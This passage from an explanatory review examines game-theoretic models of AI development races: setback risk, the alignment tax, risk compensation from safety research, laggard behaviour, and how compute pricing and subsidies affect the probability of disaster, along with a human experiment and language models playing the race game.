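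Discovery has a stronger effect on behaviour. At s = 1.5 and with no monitoring, always-safe teams prevail over always-unsafe ones only when the setback risk is above 64%. With a 50% chance of discovery, they prevail at any risk, including risks below 33%, where both teams would have earned more by cutting corners. The paper therefore suggests that a regulator may need to encourage risk-taking in long races. This argument counts only the teams' own earnings, and the case for encouraging unsafe development would be weaker if setbacks also harmed customers or the public.

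The conditionally safe strategy does much better in a long race, since losing the first round to an unsafe rival barely reduces its payoff. Without monitoring, it prevails when the setback risk is above 25%, although safety is better for both teams only above 50%. However, the payoff formula applies no setback risk to a conditionally safe team facing an unsafe rival, even though that team is unsafe in every round after the first. This would be reasonable if setbacks affected only winners. If the formula applied the full risk, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the strategy would prevail exactly when safety is better for both teams.

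In the long race, a smaller tax helps safe teams, as its advocates expect. If the cost of precautions falls from 1 to 0.1 and the unsafe speed from 1.5 to 1.05, the setback risk above which always-safe teams prevail without monitoring drops from 64% to about 7%. This threshold approaches zero as the tax does.

Real races are presumably somewhere between these extremes, and the formulas can be combined to cover that case too. Let r be the value of the prize per round divided by the value of the market per round. If the tax is tiny but not zero, and nobody monitors the teams, imitation selects safety when

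p_r > 2r / (3r + 2).

At r = 25, as in the short-race example, the boundary is 0.65. When the prize is worth as much as all the market revenue earned during the race, r is 1 and the boundary is 0.4. When the prize is worth a tenth as much, the boundary is 0.09. A company that expects steady sales and no finish line is near the bottom of this range, and one that expects a permanent lead to be worth far more than its sales during the race is near the top. Once the tax is small, reducing it further hardly moves the boundary, but making second place more valuable does.

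### Competitors with unequal connections

In the model so far, any team is equally likely to race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by a group that includes Han and his co-authors, places the teams on a network instead. Each team races only against its neighbours, adds up its payoffs from those races, and copies only its neighbours. To keep the simulations manageable, teams have only two strategies, always safe or always unsafe.

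On a square grid, where each team has four neighbours, the results are almost the same as before. They change on a scale-free network, where most teams have a few connections and a few hubs have very many. In short races on such a network, unsafe development becomes less common over most of the dilemma zone, especially when a team's neighbours also compete with one another, though a smaller dilemma zone remains.

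A likely explanation, familiar from earlier research on cooperation in networks, is that a hub's neighbours copy it when it does well and then race against it. A successful unsafe hub soon faces many unsafe rivals, while a safe hub gradually comes to face safe ones and so does better in the dilemma zone. In the simulations, hubs turn safe more readily than other teams when the risk is fairly high, which fits this explanation.

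The improvement is largest towards the top of the dilemma zone, at setback risks of around 0.65 to 0.78 when s is 1.5, and there is little or none at the low-risk end. But the zone expands at that end as the tax falls, so unequal connections are unlikely to solve the problem of a tiny tax.

The group also made some teams permanently safe, starting with the best-connected ones, the hubs. In the short-race dilemma zone, this led many of the remaining teams to choose safety. In long races with a thousand teams, making just the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the teams would have earned more by taking risks. When all teams were equally connected, making a tenth of them permanently safe had very little effect on the rest.

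These results depend on hubs earning more because they take part in more races. When each team's payoff was divided by its number of neighbours, most of the benefit disappeared. The results may also apply only partly to the few companies at the frontier of AI, which all compete with one another. They resemble the five-team race more than a network of a thousand, although suppliers, start-ups and firms that specialise in particular markets may form a network like the simulated ones.

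### People in the same race

The model had its first direct test with human players in July 2026. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each person played a technology company in one race against another participant. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, giving an expected length of nine rounds.

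The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and the two split the points if they were level. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 points, with more for an unsafe choice. A winner who had made the unsafe choice in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the pair's assigned group. A winner who had made it in half the rounds faced half that risk, and a loser faced none.

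If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, their expected totals are easy to work out. Two safe players get 59 points each. A safe player facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. An unsafe player gets 121.6(1 − p) against a safe rival and 68(1 − p) against an unsafe one, where p is the maximum risk. From these figures, Fernández Domingos and Han derive the boundaries of the game:

| Maximum risk p | Equilibria when players are always safe or always unsafe |
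|---|---|
| Below 0.515 | Both unsafe |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Both safe, and both unsafe |
| Above 0.921 | Both safe |

Two safe players are better off than two unsafe ones once p exceeds 13.2%. At 10%, both players therefore do better if both cut corners. At 60% and 90%, both would gain from being safe, but each needs to expect the other to be safe too. Under the original model's imitation rule, the same totals produce a switch to safety at about 66%, close to the two thirds derived above for a race with a single prize. This threshold lies between the 60% and 90% groups.

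The participants did not switch. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how often that player was unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour did not match the model. Its higher rate is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the later-round regressions that adjust for background. The groups differed in background, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

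The other player's behavior did seem to matter. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. This fits a large body of research on repeated games, in which people commonly respond in kind. But the estimate is less secure than it looks, because the effect is smaller and just misses the usual standard of significance in a second regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start.

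The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each full step by which a player trailed (p = 0.048). This effect is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. For players who had just been unsafe themselves, the estimates have the opposite sign, with those in the lead more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their estimates are associations and do not isolate causes, although the word "drives" in the title suggests causation.

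A trailing player also has a financial reason to cut corners. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can take the higher payment for an unsafe choice at no risk. The experiment cannot distinguish this motive from a fear of falling behind. Real developers may not be exempt from setbacks when they trail, since a company in second place can still release a dangerous system.

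### Half a step

Fernández Domingos and Han then ask which strategies would survive if players could respond to each other. They add a strategy that is unsafe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. Against an opponent who is always safe, it gains half a step in the first round and is safe for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this strategy has only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 each for two safe players. "Always safe" is therefore not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three levels of risk.

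The calculation shows that when any lead is decisive, a team can win with little recklessness. In the original model, a team had to be unsafe throughout to exploit a safe rival, and so faced the risk p_r. A team that can choose round by round needs to be unsafe only once, so even a very high p_r may not deter it.

Retaliation offers some protection, because a conditionally safe player answers a single unsafe move with one of its own and draws level again. When the maximum risk is 90%, conditional safety is the only symmetric equilibrium in the game with four strategies. At 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies are the ones that start unsafe, and two players who use them stay unsafe to the end.

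With strong imitation, this larger model predicts sharp changes between the groups, which the participants did not show. It fits their behaviour only when imitation is very weak and random changes of strategy are common. Those conditions are reasonable for people playing an unfamiliar game for twenty minutes, but a model with so much noise would fit many patterns of choice, so its fit is weak evidence that the strategies are the right ones.

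Language models have also played the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that seven of them followed no common strategy, and that models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices could respond quite differently to risk, to a rival's moves and to being ahead. They did not become steadily more reckless as the number of players rose from three to five, though the N-team formula might suggest that they would. Some models recalled the rules well but could not keep track of the state of the race, so their choices are poor evidence about strategy.

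The human experiment is useful mainly as evidence against the idea that a large enough private risk will make competing developers careful. People cut corners more often than not, even when always doing so meant a 90% chance of losing everything after a win. The experiment can't show how large a tax developers would tolerate, because the unsafe speed was 1.5 in every group. It also can't isolate the effect of competition, because every participant had exactly one rival. At worst, a participant who took the risk lost a few pounds. When a company considers skipping a safety test, managers, engineers and regulators can object, and much of the harm may fall on people who had no part in the race.

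## Stafford, Trager and Dafoe: when cheaper safety raises the risk

In the 2013 model and in Han and colleagues' race, research that lowers the alignment tax can fail to help, but it never raises the probability of disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race between two states in which such research can raise it. If researchers make the most powerful version of a technology less dangerous, states that had been holding it back may start to use it, and the overall risk may go up. This is an example of risk compensation, or taking more risk because an activity has become safer. The paper is a preliminary draft, but solving the game from its stated rules reproduces the main computed results.

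### Three levels of knowledge

The two states race to deploy a new technology, and the first to do so successfully gains a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both levels are public. In every period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α, so a state that starts behind can catch up or overtake.

Each period, a state either waits or deploys. Full deployment uses the most capable version that the state's knowledge allows and causes a disaster with probability δ0. A state at level 2 can also deploy partially, using a version that is no more capable than a level-1 state's but is better understood, which lowers the probability of disaster to δ1. A state at level 1 has no weaker version to deploy, so it must deploy fully or wait. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of disaster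 or failure.

An attempt can also fail harmlessly, and the race then continues. This happens with probability σ1 for a version with level-1 capability and σ2 for one with level-2 capability. If both states deploy in the same period, the state with the more capable version tries first, and the other tries only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally capable, the order is random.

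The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is again enmity, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. This is the 2013 scale shifted down by one point. Because e is always below 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In the paper's main example, δ1 is 0.05, σ1 is 0.5, σ2 is 0.05 and α is 0.25. The risk of full deployment, δ0, can be anything between 5% and 50%. A single attempt then has these chances:

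| Knowledge and choice | Wins | Fails harmlessly | Causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, full | 95% − δ0 | 5% | δ0 |
| Level 2, partial | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Level 1, full | 50% − δ0 | 50% | δ0 |

### When restraint holds

Stafford and colleagues look for equilibria in which both states follow the same rule and base their choices only on the current knowledge levels. When there are several, they pick the one with the lowest overall risk, which is the probability that the race ever ends in disaster.

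The simplest case is a tie at level 2, with enmity at 0.3. If both states deploy partially, the overall risk of disaster is 8.7%, and each state has an even chance of winning if there is no disaster. Each state's expected payoff is then −0.224. A state that instead deploys fully for one period gets the first try, and almost always either wins or causes a disaster. Its expected payoff is about −δ0 − 0.014, where the 0.014 covers the small chance that its attempt fails. Full deployment therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever δ0 is below 21%.

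Suppose δ0 is 30% and researchers halve it to 15%. At 30%, each state is content to deploy the partial version as long as its rival does the same. Once δ0 falls to 15%, neither state is content with the partial version even on that condition, so both deploy fully and the overall risk rises from 8.7% to 15.8%.

The paper's Proposition 1 states the general result for a tie. If σ1 is in an intermediate range and δ1 is low enough, the lowest overall risk available in equilibrium rises with δ0 until δ0 reaches a critical value. At that value the risk drops, and it then stays constant however dangerous full deployment becomes.

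When the race starts with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, there are two such drops. Stafford and colleagues show this by computation, and put the boundaries at about 17% and 20% for an enmity of 0.3. Solving the game gives slightly more exact figures:

| δ0 | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17.1% | Full | Full | Full | Rises to 18.3% |
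| 17.1% to 21.0% | Partial | Waits | Full | 9.3% to 9.8% |
| Above 21.0% | Waits | Waits | Partial | 3.7% |

At 17.1%, full deployment becomes too dangerous for the laggard, which would rather wait and hope to catch up. The leader no longer has to fear a reckless attempt by its rival, so it can settle for the partial version. At 21%, both states know they would be careful if they were tied. The leader then loses less if the laggard catches up, so it waits as well.

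The overall risk is therefore lowest when full deployment is either very safe or very dangerous. In between, making it safer can raise the overall risk. If δ0 starts at 30%, improving the powerful version alone can't bring the overall risk back down to 3.7%, because the overall risk is still about 5% even when δ0 is at its minimum of 5%.

### Two meanings of the tax

States can take fewer precautions even when the "cost of safety" falls, because the term can mean two things, and research on the powerful version raises one and lowers the other.

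The alignment tax can mean the performance a state gives up to reach a given level of safety. Suppose a treaty limits the risk of disaster to 15% per attempt. When δ0 is 30%, a state at level 2 can comply only by using the partial version, which lowers its chance of winning from 65% to 45%, a tax of 20 percentage points. If research lowers δ0 to 15%, the state can comply using the full version, and the tax is zero.

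The other meaning is the performance a state loses for each point of risk it avoids. Without a treaty, a state weighs this loss when it chooses between the two versions. With δ0 at 30%, choosing the partial version gives up 20 points of winning chance to avoid 25 points of risk, or 0.8 for each point. With δ0 at 15%, the full version wins 80% of the time, so choosing the partial version gives up 35 points to avoid only 10, or 3.5 for each point. The loss per point of risk avoided has more than quadrupled, and states stop choosing the partial version. The share of performance that the partial version sacrifices, τ, has also risen, from 31% to 44%.

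The 2013 model can't produce this effect, because every step towards safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. Reducing that amount reduces both the total loss at a given level of safety and the loss from each further step.

Research can also make restraint less of a sacrifice if it improves the version that cautious states already use. Suppose researchers reduce δ1 from 5% to 1% without changing the powerful version. If the states are tied and enmity is 0.3, partial deployment now holds as long as δ0 is at least 15.3%, compared with 21% before. If δ0 is 18%, the states switch from full to partial deployment, and the overall risk falls from 18.9% to 1.7%.

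Stafford and colleagues also suggest that researchers may sometimes do more good by working on a less potent version of a technology, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. Researchers might also hold back incremental results on the most powerful version until they have made it much safer. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers had, at the time of writing, refrained from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement could persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough while the remaining risk is still large.

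Withholding safety research has drawbacks that the model leaves out, though. States that don't share their findings may misjudge the danger, whereas in the model everyone knows δ0 exactly. Researchers would also need to know which side of the threshold they are on, which depends on how much the rivals mind losing to each other.

### Why bitter rivals benefit more from safety research

In this model, higher enmity often raises the overall risk and never lowers it. Raising enmity from 0.3 to 0.6 moves the two boundaries up to 30.5% and 33.7% and increases the peak risk from 18% to nearly 33%. Even above the second boundary, the overall risk is 8.1%, because the leader keeps deploying partially.

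But higher enmity also widens the range in which safety research helps. Cutting δ0 from 30% to 15%, in a race that starts with a gap, has opposite effects at the two levels of enmity:

| Enmity | Overall risk at δ0 = 30% | Overall risk at δ0 = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.6 | 32.1% | 16.0% |

The bitter rivals were already deploying fully and could not become less cautious, so the improvement halves their risk. The milder rivals were waiting, and the same improvement leads them to stop waiting. At 15%, both pairs deploy fully at every stage, so they end up with the same outcome.

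At even lower enmity, safety research can create a risk where there was none. When enmity is 0.15 and δ0 is above about 7%, two tied states both wait until one of them masters the technology, and the overall risk is zero. If researchers bring δ0 down to 6%, both states deploy fully and the risk is 6.3%.

Lower enmity is still better. At a δ0 of 30%, halving enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts the overall risk from 32.1% to 3.7%, while halving δ0 cuts it only to 16.0%. But the finding means that the value of safety research depends on what rivals would do without it. Someone who expects competitors to deploy whatever they can build should be more optimistic about such research than someone who believes they are holding back.

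### The performance boundary

Trager and several co-authors developed a related model in which competitors choose from a continuous range of safety and performance levels. The research group Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive web app. The group's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes the safety-performance tradeoff as a curve showing the highest performance available at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company could become safer without losing performance. But the company may use some of the improvement to increase performance instead, and under competitive pressure this can cancel the entire safety benefit.

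The cancelling stops at the performance boundary, the point past which extra performance is prohibitively costly. A company already at the boundary can't trade new safety for more performance, so any safety improvement lowers the risk. In the app's main illustration, total safety stays the same as safety gets cheaper, and begins to rise only once the companies reach the boundary. Full deployment is the equivalent limit in the two-state race, because a state already using its most capable version can't take any more risk.

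A small calculation with a single developer shows where the boundary comes in. Suppose it chooses a performance level C, and a disaster is avoided with probability exp(−C/S), where S measures how much safety research has been done. The developer gets w + C if there is no disaster and 0 if there is one, with w standing for the value of what it has without the new system. Its best choice is C = S − w, or nothing at all if S is below w. With w = 1 and a performance boundary at C = 1, the results are:

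| Safety research S | Chosen performance C | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 1 (boundary) | 39% |
| 4 | 1 | 22% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |

More safety research raises the risk up to the boundary and lowers it beyond that point. But if w is zero, the developer has nothing to lose except the new system, and it raises C exactly in step with S. The probability of disaster then stays at 63% until C reaches the boundary, which produces the flat stretch in the app.

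So the risk rises before the boundary when the developer has something valuable to protect, even in this calculation, which has no rival. This fits Stafford and colleagues' finding about enmity. A state that can tolerate losing has more to protect while it waits, so it is more restrained to begin with, and safety research can undo more of that restraint.

Modeling Cooperation is more sceptical that cheaper safety can raise the total risk. The group calls this an edge case that is highly unlikely to apply in practice, because in its model the result requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding the winner. That may be right about its model, but the risk still rises in the two-state race, which has a different rule and an improvement that affects only full deployment. A complete reversal may well be rarer than a partial offset, but the restrictive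 assumptions of one model are not much evidence of how rare.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe acknowledge that safety research may also help developers build more capable systems, and so push the boundary outwards. Some risk compensation would then return, though probably less than among companies that were far from the boundary. The techniques most likely to have this effect are those that improve safety and capability together, which supporters of a negative alignment tax praise for that reason.

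### Coarse steps and fortunate equilibria

The two-state race has sudden jumps partly because a state at level 2 can use only the full version or the partial one. Suppose that at a tie, with enmity of 0.3, one state could deploy a version slightly more capable than the partial one, at almost the same risk. It would get the first try for certain instead of half the time, and its expected payoff would improve from −0.224 to −0.190. Its rival would then have the same reason to go slightly further, and the two would keep raising capability until they reached full deployment.

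With fine enough steps, partial deployment by both states is not an equilibrium at a tie, whatever δ0 is. This is because the more capable version always goes first, so a tiny lead brings the same reward as a large one, much as in Han and colleagues' race. If luck also influenced the order, restraint could remain an equilibrium with finer steps, and states would probably adjust it gradually as δ0 changed.

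The drop at 17.1% is less fragile because it comes from the laggard's decision to deploy or wait, and a waiting laggard isn't trying to outbid anyone. Finer steps would probably move this boundary without removing it, unless they let the laggard deploy a weak, nearly harmless version.

The example also assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium. At a tie with enmity of 0.3, full deployment by both states is an equilibrium at every δ0 in the example. A state gains little by holding back when its rival is deploying fully, because the rival will probably end the race anyway, and any catastrophe it caused would be global. Careful and reckless behaviour are therefore both stable above 21%, and Stafford and colleagues' method selects the careful equilibrium. If the states settled on the reckless equilibrium instead, making full deployment safer would always reduce the risk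 at a tie.

In a race that starts with a gap, some of the effect survives even if the states always settle on the most dangerous equilibrium. The overall risk then drops only once as δ0 rises, at about 19%, where the laggard stops deploying and the risk falls from about 20% to just under 10%. Cutting δ0 from 30% to 15% still raises the risk, from 11% to 16%, but this increase is much smaller than the one from 3.7%. The general conclusion that safety research can backfire is more robust than the size of the effect in the published charts, because the charts show the best case for restraint, where there is the most restraint to lose.

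Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that rivals may fail to coordinate on the safer outcome. In their computations, the difference between the best and worst equilibria is largest when the incentive to trade safety for performance is moderate. In that range, states avoid the riskier choice only if they expect their rival to avoid it too, so verification might do as much good as technical research.

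### The frustrated laggard

The laggard also matters for the paper's second finding, on whether close races are more dangerous. Unlike the runner-up in the 2013 model with public capabilities, the laggard here makes real attempts, and each attempt may cause a disaster.

The laggard's behavior depends on enmity multiplied by what Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance, 1 − σ1, the probability that an attempt with level-1 capability ends the race by victory or disaster. Their Proposition 2 applies when δ1 is low, δ0 is intermediate, and knowledge advances either slowly enough or quickly enough. If the product is at most 2δ1, nobody deploys before mastering the technology and there is no risk. If the product is somewhat higher, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when the laggard catches up. Above a further threshold, the laggard gambles, and catching up makes the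 race safer because the laggard can then get the same capability at a risk of δ1 instead of δ0.

The difference can be large. One of the paper's charts sets δ0 at 11%, δ1 at 1%, σ2 at 0.75 and α at 1%. Solving the game at a point within that chart, with an enmity of 0.9 and a low-tech performance of 14%, gives an overall risk of about 41% when one state is behind and about 7% when they are level. Each of the laggard's attempts has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. It makes them anyway because its rival will probably win if it waits, and at this level of enmity it considers a rival's win nearly as bad as a disaster.

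This is an extreme example. The laggard needs about a hundred periods on average to gain one level of knowledge, so it may gamble many times before it has a safer option. If knowledge advanced faster or the rivals disliked each other less, the laggard would have more reason to wait.

There is little direct evidence about laggards. Fernández Domingos and Han argue that falling behind drove unsafe choices in their 2026 experiment, where players who trailed were more likely to act unsafely after a round in which both had been safe. But losers in that experiment faced no setback, whereas a laggard in the two-state race suffers any disaster along with everyone else. Stafford and colleagues mention Russia's tactical nuclear weapons as a possible example of a state taking more risk because it fears falling behind, but one example chosen because it fits the claim can't test it.

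Both of the paper's propositions also hold when a disaster harms mainly the state that causes it, and when more than two states compete. With three states, the safest arrangement at intermediate levels of enmity and low-tech performance can be two leaders and one laggard. The results are largely similar when even the highest level of knowledge carries some risk.

A third country that wants to reduce the danger could in principle help the laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their result as a general argument for either. Slightly strengthening a weak laggard may be just enough to make it gamble, and they think it may be more effective to build institutions that reduce enmity or to offer both sides incentives not to deploy. Jensen and colleagues also find it difficult to choose whom to help in a model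 of subsidies for computing power. Supporting the more safety-conscious developer reliably promotes safety only if it is much more safety-conscious than its competitors.

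## Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager: the tax as an elasticity

Developers in the model by Jensen and colleagues pay for their capability, rather than receiving it by chance as in the 2013 model. They buy computing power at a price r per unit and divide it between performance and safety. A government or a cloud company may be able to affect r, and the model shows whether a higher or lower price makes a disaster less likely.

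Performance p and safety s depend on compute through two power laws:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p is the compute spent on performance and X_s the compute spent on safety. B and A are the productivity of performance work and safety work, and β and α determine how quickly the results of each grow with compute. If β is 0.5, quadrupling X_p doubles performance. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a developer with s = 4 avoids causing one four times out of five.

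The tax is θ (theta), roughly the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1% and the compute used for safety stays the same. When θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe. θ can also be negative, which Jensen and colleagues think might happen where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market with a similar incentive. Firms that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay its provider more for a safer one. Competition among these firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety.

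A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Against one rival, a 10% lead gives it a 52.4% chance. In the two-developer game at the start, this would correspond to a decisiveness k of only about 1/4, so small leads matter little in this model. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer loses d if there is one.

Jensen and colleagues calculate the risk of disaster in two ways. In their main version, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so two developers with s = 4 avoid one with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the same two developers avoid one with probability 80%.

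### When dearer compute makes the race safer

Suppose a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by a factor c. The extra safety compute multiplies s by c^α, but performance grows by a factor of c^β, which multiplies s by c^(−θβ). Together, these multiply s by c^(α − θβ), so safety grows with scale only if θ is below α/β.

When α and β are both 0.5, this threshold is 1. Doubling all compute then raises the odds of safety by 19% at θ = 0.5, leaves them unchanged at θ = 1 and lowers them by 16% at θ = 1.5. Above the threshold, a developer must spend a growing share of its compute on safety to keep the odds of safety constant as its system becomes more capable.

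Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, a higher compute price makes the equilibrium safer if and only if θ is above α/β. This holds for both ways of adding up the danger. They checked the result numerically at many parameter values, using a program in which each developer chooses its best reply to the other's last choice until neither changes. They acknowledge that this is not a strict proof.

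Simple algebra also gives a reason to expect the result. If the price doubles and spending stays the same, every developer has half as much compute. Performance falls by the same proportion for everyone, so nobody's chance of winning changes. Safety is multiplied by 2^(θβ − α), just as if A had changed by that factor. A higher price therefore has the same effect as an increase in the productivity of safety research above the threshold and a decrease below it. At the threshold, it has no effect.

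Developers do offset part of such a gain. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of Jensen's series building up the model step by step, a higher A leads developers to increase performance as well as safety. This is mild risk compensation, and safety still improves overall.

To get a sense of the size of these effects, take the sample values in Jensen's code project *ai dynamic game*, where A and B are 10, α and β are 0.5, d is 1 and the price is 0.1. Solving the main version of the model for two identical developers, at this price and at a tenth of it, gives:

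| Tax θ | Disaster probability at r = 0.01 | Disaster probability at r = 0.1 | Performance at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.1% | 9.5% | 11.4 |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.8% | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 35.5% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 20.9% | 20.8% | 1.0 |

This threshold separates the conditions in which a price rise helps from those in which it hurts, whereas the thresholds in the earlier models separate safe equilibria from reckless ones. The disaster probability does not change abruptly as θ passes 1, and developers buy some safety and accept some risk on both sides of the threshold.

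In this example, a tenfold rise in the price of compute doubles the probability of disaster at θ = 0 but lowers it by only about a tenth of a percentage point at θ = 1.5. So even someone confident that θ is above the threshold can't assume that expensive compute will make disaster much less likely.

When θ is between zero and the threshold, cheaper compute makes the race safer, but better performance algorithms make it more dangerous. Cheaper compute helps safety work as well as performance work, while an algorithm that raises only B helps performance alone. Doubling B for everyone multiplies safety by 2^(−θ) at any given level of spending, so safety falls whenever θ is positive. With θ at 0.5 and the price at 0.01, doubling B raises the disaster probability from 26.9% to 31.9%.

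### Why a very high tax can be safer

In the table, a higher tax does not always raise the probability of disaster. At a price of 0.1, that probability is higher at θ = 0.5 than at either 0 or 1.5.

The reason is that a high θ also makes restraint more effective, since giving up 1% of performance raises the odds of safety by about θ%. With two identical developers and d = 1, adding performance benefits a developer only while its own chance of causing a disaster is below 1/(6θ). This limit is 33% at θ = 0.5 and 11% at θ = 1.5. Both developers therefore choose lower performance, 1.0 at θ = 1.5 compared with 9.9 at zero tax.

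Developers can build less capable systems because the prize is fixed. Only relative performance decides who wins, so if both build something a tenth as capable, each still has an even chance of the same prize. If customers paid more for a better system, or if a system had to reach some minimum performance to be worth anything, developers would have a reason to keep building capable ones. It would then be much harder to keep risk low at a high tax.

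### Which side of the threshold

Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ. They cite many experiments in which a neural network's performance follows a power law in compute, but much less research on how safety scales. A 2022 study they cite, by Bai and colleagues, found that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. If harmlessness improves when the whole model gets larger, α is greater than θβ and cheaper compute is safer. But harmless answers from a chatbot are a narrow measure of safety, and the relationship may not hold for systems that could cause the sort of disaster considered in the race model.

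At the threshold, s depends only on the ratio of safety compute to performance compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar assumption about a single regulated laboratory, where safety knowledge grows with the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. The regulator in that model changes the shares directly. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. These percentages come from assumed risks. A price rise, by contrast, makes every use of compute more expensive and lets the developer decide which one to cut.

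In Jensen and colleagues' model, the extra money paid when the price rises has no further effect on the race. If a government instead collected that money as a tax and spent it on safety research that raised A for everyone, the policy could reduce the risk even somewhat below the threshold. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, should fund safety research.

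### Cheap compute for one developer

A cloud company can also offer a discount to only one of two rival developers. If the two are otherwise identical, a small discount for one has half the effect on overall safety of the same discount for both, so it lowers safety whenever θ is above α/β.

Jensen and colleagues show what happens as one developer's price falls while the other's stays at 1. Unless θ is low, the probability of a safe outcome falls at first. It then recovers as the discount grows, and approaches 1 as the price approaches zero. The developer with the discount eventually gets so far ahead that extra performance hardly improves its chance of winning, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety. By then the other developer also has little to gain from performance, and it will be careful too as long as a disaster would harm it.

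With a smaller lead, the developer that is behind still has enough chance of winning to make competing worthwhile. In a summary of *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that a small advantage can be especially bad for safety because laggards may trade safety for performance to catch up.

In the sample values for θ = 1, cutting one developer's price by two thirds raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60% and lowers its chance of causing a disaster from 16.1% to 14.6%. The rival's chance of causing a disaster rises to 16.5%, and the overall probability of disaster falls only slightly, from 29.6% to 28.7%.

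Jensen and colleagues point out that the result for large discounts depends on the prize being fixed. If developers valued performance for its own sake, the leader would keep using some of its cheap compute to improve performance, and safety would not necessarily approach certainty.

The model also doesn't allow developers to enter or leave the race. In the same example, once a rival pays less than about a twelfth of the normal price, the other developer would do better to stop building performance. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen suspects that some of the model's odder results arise because outmatched developers take more risks when they might otherwise give up. If they could withdraw, a large discount would probably start to improve safety sooner. But cheap compute might also attract new competitors, which would counteract that improvement.

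### Choosing whom to help

When the developers differ in productivity, which one to subsidise depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues consider a case in which one developer is twice as productive as the other at performance research and a subsidy halves the recipient's price. When θ is moderately high, the best policy is to subsidise the more productive developer, because this widens the gap and relieves the leader of some competitive pressure. At still higher values of θ, giving no subsidy is best, and subsidising the more productive developer is still better than subsidising the less productive one.

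With a low θ, both developers are willing to invest in safety even when they are close, so there is less reason to separate them. If each can cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive developer is then better than subsidising the leader. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the leader is better whenever θ is above −1.

Whether subsidising the more careful developer makes the race safer depends on why that developer is careful. In one version of the model, the developers disagree about A: the careful one correctly thinks safety is hard to achieve, while its rival thinks it is easy. Subsidising the careful developer is safer if the rival is wildly overconfident and only the winner can cause a disaster, but subsidising the rival can be safer if it is only somewhat overconfident.

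In another version, the careful developer has a higher d, meaning that it expects to lose more in a disaster. Here it is often better to subsidise the *less* careful developer, as in Jensen's examples with α and β at 0.5, both at θ = 0.5 and at θ = 1.5. A developer that fears disaster less gives up more safety when it falls behind, so giving it an advantage does more to improve safety.

This is an uncomfortable basis for policy, since a company that expected the subsidy would have a reason to appear reckless. It is also not a general rule. In another of Jensen and colleagues' examples, safety research is ten times as productive and performance research half as productive, and subsidising the more fearful developer is safer when θ is high.

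Jensen concludes in the summary that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably be much better. The paper does not model such a discount, but its results make the reason for preferring it clear. With an ordinary discount, the developer decides how much of the new compute goes to safety, while a conditional discount requires some safety in exchange for the compute. The conditional discount would still need an audit that can distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, and it would have to be large enough to outweigh the performance a developer gives up to pass.

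## Whether fear of disaster outweighs the tax: static models that disagree

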